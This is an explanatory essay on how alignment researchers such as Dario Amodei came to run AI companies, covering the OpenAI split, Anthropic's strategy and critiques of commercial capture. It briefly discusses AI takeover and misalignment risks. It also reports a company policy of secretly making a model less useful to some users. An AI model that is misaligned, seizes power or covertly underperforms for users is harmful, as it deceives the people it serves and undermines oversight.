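# What happens to safety priorities when alignment researchers become AI company executives

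## The alignment researchers who came to run AI companies

Several people who began by studying how to keep artificial intelligence safe now hold senior posts at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The clearest example is Dario Amodei, who in 2016 was the first-named author of an early technical paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Ten years later he is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the most capable families of AI models. The effect of such a move on a person's priorities matters because these companies still largely decide for themselves how fast they build and how carefully they test.

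Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including research on how to do so. Capabilities are what a system can do, and the term also covers work to extend them. A frontier AI company trains models that are among the most capable of their time. Alignment and capabilities are hard to separate in practice, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Several of the people below helped invent such a method.

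### Who moved where

Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, all then at Google, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman. The paper turned a rather philosophical worry about advanced AI into five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. It might need more guidance than its owners have time to give. It might learn about electrical sockets by putting a wet mop in one, or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

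Amodei joined OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, in mid-2016. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a July 2017 interview in which Amodei said that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. Amodei later became research director and then vice president of research. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a say, subject to his board, in nearly every decision that affects safety, including how much computing power goes to alignment research, when a model is ready for release, which customers and investors to accept, and what the company tells governments.

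Few of the others hold that kind of power.

| Person | Work on safety | Later post | What the post controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | "Concrete Problems"; OpenAI's safety team | Chief executive, Anthropic | Budgets, releases, deals, public positions |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team from 2023 | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence, from 2025 | The whole agenda of a company that set out to sell nothing before superintelligence |
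| Shane Legg | Early writing on the dangers of machine superintelligence; alignment papers | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | Research direction and advice; Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory and Alphabet owns it |
| John Schulman | "Concrete Problems"; alignment research at Anthropic, 2024–25 | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab, from 2025 | Research direction |
| Jan Leike | Alignment research at DeepMind and OpenAI | Alignment research lead, Anthropic, from 2024 | A research team's agenda, but neither releases nor the company's budget |
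| Jared Kaplan | None of note before OpenAI | Co-founder and chief science officer, Anthropic | Research direction |

Legg, Leike and Amodei co-wrote, with Christiano and two others, a 2017 paper on training AI agents from human judgements of which behaviour was better. The technique grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Sutskever is a different kind of borderline case, because he made his name by making neural networks more capable. He was OpenAI's chief scientist for years and turned publicly to alignment only in 2023. Kaplan was a physics professor who came to AI through research on scaling, the study of how models improve as they grow. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to Tech Brew (2026), but she is a manager, not a researcher.

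By a strict count, only one person, Amodei, has made alignment research their main work and then become chief executive of a company with frontier models. It is hard to generalise from one case, which is why so much of the discussion focuses on what happened to him at OpenAI.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Three reconstructions of that dispute appeared in 2026. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote one, which To Vima republished. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published another in The New Yorker in April, and Kevin Roose published the third in The Atlantic on 29 September. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Dated emails deserve more trust here than anyone's memory of a conversation, because much of the testimony comes from people who took one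 side or the other, and the two sides now compete for the same customers.

The trouble began in 2017, when money ran short and Elon Musk, OpenAI's main backer, was pulling away. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a catastrophic AI arms race. He suggested that the laboratories might form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to The New Yorker's account, which Alexander reproduces, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the same point, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

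This led to what people at OpenAI called the "Countries Plan". According to Hagey, Hedley's slides gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. In Roose's account, Sutskever was also involved. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of the Atlantic article, describes an auction among governments for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology out of private hands, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), also based on Roose's account,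 names the United States, China and Russia.

In December 2017, Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, warning that the plan would feed an arms race instead of calming it, could lead to human rights atrocities, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Hagey reports that Amodei saw selling AGI to rival powers as "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email shows that Amodei took the plan seriously enough to fight it, but not that anyone had decided on a sale. Hagey says only that people at OpenAI briefly discussed the idea, and according to Roose they dropped it once Microsoft invested.

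OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft over a $1 billion investment led to another dispute. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The most likely way to keep that promise would be to merge into the other project, so Amodei wanted the investment contract to deny Microsoft a veto over any such merger.

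Accounts of what happened next differ. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the term. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it. According to 量子位, Altman agreed to deal with the request, but left it out of the contract and let Amodei think it was included. Altman says he does not remember the dispute. Both summaries draw on the same article, so they are not independent.

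By then Amodei had begun to keep a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. One involved GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI offered to selected customers in 2020. Amodei asked for the list of customers approved to test it, received one, and later found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. That year Altman also proposed giving the rapper Kanye West early access, but Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, blocked it. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Sutskever, amount in Farrow and Marantz's words to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever's complaints contributed to the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023.

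Colleagues also complained about Amodei, and their complaints matter more to the question of motive than the colourful episodes do. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would simply declare a course of action the morally right one, which let him win any argument quickly and infuriated people outside the safety group. Managers suspected him of using safety to gather decision-making power. To Vima's text contains plenty of details that fit that suspicion. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project. He was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In 2019 he asked for a promotion and got it, along with a promise of as much publicity as the co-founders. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way, and she answered it point by point.

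None of this shows that the worry about safety was insincere. Someone who thinks a technology could be catastrophic has good reason to want control over it, but someone who likes control would want it too. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and one person can have both.

### The exit

By 2019 Amodei was writing to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could override it. Critics now raise the same worry about his own company. He thought about moving to DeepMind, but Kaplan suggested that the people who cared about safety start their own company.

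In 2020 they prepared to leave. Seven of them set up a private chat channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Amodei gave Altman a set of conditions for staying. Roose reports that the crucial one was giving the safety team the power to stop a product release, and that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped to force a compromise. Hagey reports instead that Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and would not work with Brockman. He may well have asked for all of these things. A veto for the safety team would have constrained whoever ran the company, while a direct line to the board would mainly have strengthened Amodei. How readers see the episode will depend a good deal on which demand seems to have mattered more.

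OpenAI did not agree, and lawyers negotiated what the participants called "the Divorce". The departing group got a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, in exchange for a year without poaching, and could take some internal research documents. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. At an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, Amodei announced that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. OpenAI cut off their access to the call, their email and their laptops before the meeting ended.

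Accounts differ on how many people left. Fortune counts seven founders. Hagey writes that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others left within weeks, and Tech Brew reports that roughly 14 senior researchers went with them. These numbers are roughly consistent if seven announced the departure and the rest followed during the recruiting window.

During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, including OpenAI, tried to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. In keeping with this, his 2021 founding vision for Anthropic was a laboratory of about 50 people, in a world where building AGI might cost about $10 billion. Anthropic had about 160 employees by summer 2023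 and several thousand by winter 2025.

### An advocate of scale

At OpenAI, Amodei helped build the models as well as researching safety. In 2017, the year of the arms-race email, he argued in a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", that machine intelligence is largely a matter of scale, and that bigger models trained with more computing power would be smarter. The essay helped to turn OpenAI towards large language models. His group later worked out scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model will improve as it grows, and he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

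Amodei was nervous about the results, to the point of paranoia in Alexander's description, and repeatedly argued that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release, but he kept building. The people fighting from 2017 to 2020 all wanted to make very powerful AI and disagreed about who should control it and on what terms. That essay complicates the view that Amodei started out on the side of caution and later moved to the side of capabilities.

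### Three explanations

If Anthropic now gives more weight to products and to stronger models than you would expect from the 75/25 memo, one explanation is that Amodei's beliefs changed. Given how much happened in AI after 2020, a reasonable person might have concluded that useful safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that this access requires revenue. If that is why Amodei's beliefs changed, we would expect him to give reasons that follow the evidence and to stick to them when they cost the company money.

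Or his beliefs may have stayed the same while the job constrained him. A laboratory of 50 people can delay releasing a model for six months without much trouble, but a company with thousands of employees and large computing bills will find it harder. If the job constrained him, the company's policy changes should follow its need for money more closely than they follow news about risk, and another chief executive would do much the same.

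The remaining possibility is a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who gets the job rather than how the job changes them. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, and the one who became chief executive of a frontier AI company was the one who had written 26 pages on the power of scale. Of the others, Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and Steinhardt became a university professor. If the researchers who end up running companies were already inclined to build AI, their priorities may have changed little.

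A handful of cases is too few to separate these explanations cleanly. We can't observe what Amodei would think now if he had stayed on a two-person safety team, and Christiano is a poor stand-in because he chose a different path, for reasons that presumably also shape his views. The technology, the company and Amodei's responsibilities all grew over the same few years, so their effects are hard to tell apart by timing. Sutskever's company set out to avoid the pressure of selling products, but he came to the subject so differently that the comparison is of limited use.

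Beliefs are also hard to observe. Amodei told Fortune that "AI safety continues to be the highest-level focus," and a chief executive would have reason to say that under any of the three explanations. The explanations can also overlap, since years of meeting investors and rivals can change what a person sincerely thinks. Dates help somewhat, because the essay on scale came more than three years before Amodei became chief executive and so cannot be a product of that job. Even in 2017, though, he was working at a laboratory that badly needed money.

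## The case that safety-minded insiders steer better

People who left safety research, or the funding of it, for an AI company give much the same argument, which doesn't depend on their motives being pure. They say someone will build very powerful AI with or without them, and how dangerous it is will depend on how it is built. Learning to build it safely requires access to the most capable models, and a company that succeeds with such models can influence rivals, customers and lawmakers. If all of that is right, the world is safer with a careful company among the leading developers than without one.

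Amodei (2026) uses that last comparison himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he recalls founding Anthropic on the theory that AI would be less dangerous overall with the company than without it. A company could pass this test and still be very dangerous, as long as the world without it would be worse.

Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about how AI systems might seize power. He left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the disaster. He joined anyway because he thinks frontier companies are better placed than others to do some useful things, such as running alignment research on the best models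 and publishing it, demonstrating alarming AI behaviour, setting industry norms and arguing for the right regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors and guesses that the benefit outweighs its contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. His decision didn't rest entirely on that guess, because he also thinks one person's work can do good inside a company that does harm overall.

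Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to advise it on preparing for more advanced AI. He reasoned that the main advantage of working at a nonprofit would have been neutrality, but that nobody would have regarded him as neutral anywhere because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. That reason applies to almost nobody else, but the rest of his case is more general.

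### Someone will build it anyway

One objection to joining a race you consider dangerous is that everyone in it could give the same excuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. If AI companies are in that position, they would all prefer to go slower but none dares to slow down first, so a careful company that races is part of the problem.

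Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a poor description of the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that too many of the players have no wish to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others might gladly accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. If Anthropic dropped out, they would welcome having one less competitor and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the field, Karnofsky would expect only a slight slowdown.

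Amodei gave a more technical reason in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself wherever someone combines enough data and computing power, and that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. He has since supported slowing down, but he still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. The same reasoning now appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which states that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

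Carlsmith's case for Anthropic depends almost entirely on this claim. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk, and the only defence he finds viable for trying to build it is that someone else would do so instead. He adds that people can also use this defence badly, when they really want to be part of the action. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, no company would be allowed to try. Amodei's case depends less on the claim, because he also wants the benefits for their own sake and believes that people can build AI safely. If rivals would stop when Anthropic stopped, Carlsmith's case for the company would mostly fail, while Amodei's would only get weaker.

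The claim is also much stronger today than when Amodei left OpenAI. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that around 2019 only a few organisations were seriously pursuing AGI, and their leaders were at least fairly anxious about it. Karnofsky accepted that if the worried people had withdrawn ten years ago, they would have slowed AI development much more than they could now. But he still thought the effect would have been moderate, and less valuable because nobody had much use for the extra time. Some of the worried people also built GPT-3, which helped attract the competitors who now make withdrawal look pointless. Karnofsky replies that others were close to noticing what such models could do, which only partly answers the objection.

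### How much depends on the builder

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices rather than being fixed. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can be made "very small".

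*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's early statement of strategy, left open how hard alignment would be and described a range of possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and a careful company does little to prevent catastrophe because catastrophe was unlikely anyway. If it is hard but soluble, a large scientific effort could make the difference. If it is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". So careful building matters most in the middle of the range. Anthropic added that signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume it might be in that case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

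The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has no choice about which part of the range to believe in. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that Amodei mostly asserts that they can. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside the economic and social effects. He doubts that even the best current practice comes close to what superintelligence would require.

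This debate rests on a disagreement about whether partial success helps. Some pessimists think that safety measures achieve almost nothing until they pass a critical threshold, so a company that makes small improvements has not improved the odds. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand this position and failed. He expects AI systems to be somewhat misaligned in the way people are, with a mixture of drives, and not set on taking over the world. If so, modest measures could get useful work out of roughly human-level systems, including research on how to make their successors safer.

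### Why the research needs frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic gave several reasons why studying small models wouldn't be enough, although it would be cheaper and would add little to the race. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models. Constitutional AI trains a model to judge its own answers against written principles, and in debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers also need to see how a method holds up as models grow, because they are worried about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on small ones are unlikely to convince anybody of the danger.

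Anthropic says that paying to use a rival's model doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers need to control a model to study its internal workings and how training changes it. The company also wanted people who knew how to get new safety research into products quickly.

These are good reasons for wanting to work close to the frontier, but weaker reasons for wanting to lead. They also have no natural stopping point, since researchers will always be able to learn something from the next model that they can't learn from the present one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) partly addresses this. It argues that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because studying the alignment of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models offer so much to learn that an extra year or two would be very valuable. That seems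 reasonable, but it leaves companies that make their money from the next model to decide when there is enough to study.

### How the race to the top should work

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the idea that a successful, careful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. He stresses that this differs from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The first step is to make a safety measure practical. Karnofsky uses the common term "safety tax" for the money, staff time or speed a company gives up to be safer. He compares reducing it to developing solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on price. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, are a similar case. They took a lot of work to function at all, and more to become cheap enough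 to run. Once one company has done that work, others can adopt the result without repeating all the mistakes.

Rivals also need a reason to adopt it, and recruitment can provide one. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

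Finally, lawmakers can pass a rule more easily when several companies already follow it and know what it costs. Karnofsky doesn't see how the risk could become really low without government, so he sees voluntary practices partly as prototypes for regulation. Anthropic (2026) likewise says it had hoped its own safety policy would lead to an industry standard and then to law, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

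A company with popular models can do some good even if nobody copies it, because it can see how people use the models and how the models misbehave, and can publish what it finds. Karnofsky also hopes for a feedback loop in which researchers who care about safety join the company that takes it most seriously, and their talent gives that company enough of an edge to offset the competitive disadvantage of its safety measures.

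It is harder to tell whether X spreads because it works or because it sounds good. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic, where cultural fit matters, will cite X whether or not it moved them, and that other companies will get a false idea of its importance. The mechanism should also work better for practices that candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy, than for the quality of internal monitoring. In *Anthropic*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak made a more basic complaint about the 2023 strategy, asking why other laboratories would take any notice of published safety work. The strategy didn't address that question, but the recruitment story at least offers an answer.

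This argument applies mostly to measures that do little harm to a company's business, though. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes his aim as getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because demands that hurt the business a lot and achieve little provoke a backlash. Carlsmith is wary of any account of Anthropic's good influence that depends on the company accepting large commercial losses. If the most important measure turns out to be waiting a year before training the next model, recruits' preferences seem unlikely to persuade rivals to wait too, and Amodei himself looks to governments and industry-wide agreements for that.

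### What leading costs

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. In a race to the top, the leading company has more influence on the others, but its lead also accelerates the field. Anthropic acknowledged a similar trade-off in 2023. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, and that it generally didn't publish capabilities research.

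In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz stresses this point. He says Anthropic is running two races at once, to superintelligence and to better practice, and draws its rivals into both. If a company in second place can still exert much of the influence, the case for leading rests only on the extra influence that comes with first place, which has to outweigh the extra acceleration.

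The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose every existing company has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company with a 5% risk takes over 30% of the field. Average risk falls to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%. If the careful company's example also leads rivals to lower their risk to 9%, the average falls to 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 5% = 7.8%.

Now suppose its presence also speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety work and raising all the risks by the same factor. The gain disappears once that factor reaches 10 ÷ 7.8, or about 1.28.

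| Invented case | Average risk before any speed-up | Factor that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals only, at 10% | 10% | None |
| Careful company at 5% has 30% of the field | 8.5% | 1.18 |
| Its example also lowers rivals to 9% | 7.8% | 1.28 |
| As above, but its own risk is really 8% | 8.7% | 1.15 |

The last row shows how much depends on the careful company judging itself correctly. The starting point of 10% may also be too high. Carlsmith warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. If they had stayed at other companies and kept the risk there at 9%, the 7.8% should be compared with 9%, and a factor of 1.15 would be enough to cancel the gain.

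A bigger problem is that the averaging assumes one company's system decides the outcome, and that each company's chance of being that one matches its share of the field. Wiblin raised the possibility that the most reckless company determines what happens, or that a terrorist looks for the model with the fewest safeguards. If any developer can cause the catastrophe independently, and the rivals together pose a 10% risk, adding a careful company with a 5% risk raises the total to 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. To bring it back to 10%, the newcomer's example would have to cut the rivals' risk by nearly half, to about 5.3%.

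Karnofsky agreed that Wiblin would be right to worry if safety measures never spread beyond Anthropic. If they did spread, he expected most of the world's AI systems, with most of the resources, to be on the side of law and order and able to detect and obstruct the bad ones. He noted that civilisation survives even though criminals ignore rules that bind the police. He accepted that biological weapons are a harder case, because attack may be so much easier than defence. For a risk like that, the second calculation may be closer to the truth.

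### What must be true

For the argument to succeed, all or nearly all of the following must hold:

- Other companies would build AI of similar power at about the same time if the careful company didn't exist.
- Its models really are less dangerous than theirs, by a margin that matters.
- Partial safety measures reduce the risk partially, and alignment is neither trivial nor impossible.
- The necessary research requires frontier models of the company's own.
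- Rivals or governments take up the measures that matter most, including some expensive ones.
- The company adds less to the speed of the race than it takes away from the danger.
- It would stop if the evidence turned against it.
- The people in charge go on judging that evidence soundly after years of running a business.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, says he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could achieve and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

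Karnofsky calls it "totally legitimate" to worry that his family's large stake in Anthropic distorts his views, and he advises people not to trust him. Matuschak's main objection to the 2023 strategy was that it never discussed incentives, although the founders, funders, employees and company would all face enormous pressure to accelerate.

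## The case that commercial pressure captures them

Commercial capture happens when a company's need for revenue, investors or market position comes to determine decisions that should be based on safety. Critics who think this has happened at Anthropic disagree about how. Some accuse its leaders of bad faith and see their warnings as marketing or a bid for favourable rules. Others think the leaders are sincere but have come to see whatever helps the company as good for safety. Still others think the leaders' beliefs hardly matter, because competition would force anyone in their place to do much the same.

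The remedy also depends on the cause. If executives are acting in bad faith, a more honest chief executive would fix the problem. If their priorities have drifted, outsiders need the power to overrule the people inside. If competition determines what companies do, neither remedy would help much unless rivals also had to slow down.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

Accusations of bad faith became more common in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction and Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", his call to slow AI development. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. Customers who hear that AI might soon take over the internet can reasonably conclude that it could handle routine work such as invoicing. Legum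 (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own models.

A more elaborate accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks readers to imagine makers of new drugs designing the approval process for generics, and making it so expensive that no generic reaches the market. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-source model, which anyone can download and run. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Anthropic can easily pay for such tests, but a small developer may not be able to. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thinks the more immediate danger is letting the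 people who build AI decide how the public governs it, a complaint that doesn't depend on whether the warnings are true.

Alexander replied in October 2026 that all the stories of a corporate plot are clearly false. He first cites people who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent deep learning, have campaigned on the danger since 2023. Some people gave up money so that they could warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

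His best argument is that Amodei was worried about AI ten years before he had a product to sell, so he wouldn't have made up the worry to sell it. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate on strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity. By July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei was telling an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made much the same argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He said the idea that the concerns are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because they are decades old, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

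I take the dates to settle one thing, which is that Amodei didn't invent the danger for commercial reasons.

Alexander's evidence that Amodei has long feared AI can't show what he has done with that belief since. A person can sincerely hold a fear for years and still voice it when that suits the company, or use it to argue for the remedy that suits the company. Hinton and Bengio's warnings don't support Anthropic's plan either, because someone can share the fear and think that nobody should be building these systems. Amodei had no investors in 2013, so the debate that year isn't evidence of how having investors affects his judgement. Someone who thinks commercial pressure gradually changes executives' judgement can accept all of Alexander's evidence, because that view assumes they were sincere at the start.

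Warnings can also work as advertising without anyone intending it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon believes what he says, but he objects that a machine powerful enough to end humanity also sounds worth an enormous share of society's money.

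Alexander's remaining argument is that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". That depends on how far the warnings go. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* observes that talk of risk helps a chief executive up to a point, because it is hard to promise superintelligence without mentioning danger, but that talk leading to a pause would hurt. This seems about right. So a warning looks less like marketing the more it threatens the company's own plans.

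The question of who profits also applies to critics of AI safety. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups, who have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated, have promoted the claim that safety warnings are a corporate "psyop".

### Sincere people who drift

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Two months earlier, the company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Under two new policies introduced with Fable 5, Anthropic would keep all user data for 30 days to help it catch people trying to get around the safeguards, and would secretly make the model less useful to anyone using it to develop frontier language models. The company expected the second policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up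 developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It soon dropped the secrecy, and now tells users when it passes such requests to an older model.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks both policies made excellent commercial sense. Data about how customers work helps a company improve its products, and few companies want to help their competitors. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson says he sees a hard-nosed business decision where Anthropic's employees see a regrettable but necessary safety decision. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), he argues more fully that the safety justifications work because, to Anthropic, they "aren't justifications". He thinks people there really believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously, and that this belief excuses one decision after another. Every resulting policy also suits the business,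 which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He adds that the belief helps with hiring, since researchers get to build the most powerful technology in the world and be the careful ones.

The coincidence is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who believes in a race to the top expects safety and business to go together much of the time, because rivals will copy only practices they can afford. To show drift, Thompson would need cases where the two conflicted and Anthropic chose business while people inside still described the choice as safety. He mentions a case that points the other way, Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he treats it as proof that the company wants the final say over AI. If he reads profitable decisions as self-interest and costly ones as a desire for control, it is hard to see what Anthropic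 could do that would count against his argument.

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with research teams at AI Safety Camp, argued that Amodei's circle had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. That claim about the speed of AI needs its own evidence, but his discussion of their reasons bears more directly on capture. At OpenAI, they said that someone else would build large models anyway, and that getting ahead would give careful people time to make the models safe. They also said that scaling early would avoid a sudden jump later, when developers might have a large stock of unused computing power. Ellen objects that someone racing to the bottom could make this last argument just as well, and that Sam Altman did make it. This is a useful warning sign, because a reason that supports building faster in almost any circumstances does little to help people decide whether they should.

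Ellen also describes a pattern that he thinks has repeated three times. Founders express worries about safety, which attracts worried engineers and early funders, and then the company comes to depend on large technology firms for computing power and billions of dollars. Anthropic did turn to outside investors after its first two funding rounds. But Ellen's evidence about the OpenAI years doesn't fit well with the idea that their priorities drifted. If these people were accelerating AI before they had a company, the company didn't change them, and a selection effect is the better explanation.

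Mikhail Samin's case is closer to what people usually imagine as drift. He collects testimony from people who believed Amodei had promised that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities. They include Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that bought a stake in Anthropic. The writer Gwern came away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier. When a critic later asked several employees about this, some answered that not pushing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time.

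Drift might well look like this from inside, with a promise becoming a priority and then being dropped. An honest misunderstanding would look similar. The evidence is what listeners remember, and several of them could have mistaken a vague remark for a firm promise, or they could have understood Amodei exactly as he intended. Samin quotes another writer's list of possible explanations, which includes over-eager listeners, poor communication, a change of mind, deliberate vagueness, lying and self-deception. Under most of these explanations, investors and employees should rely less on private reassurances.

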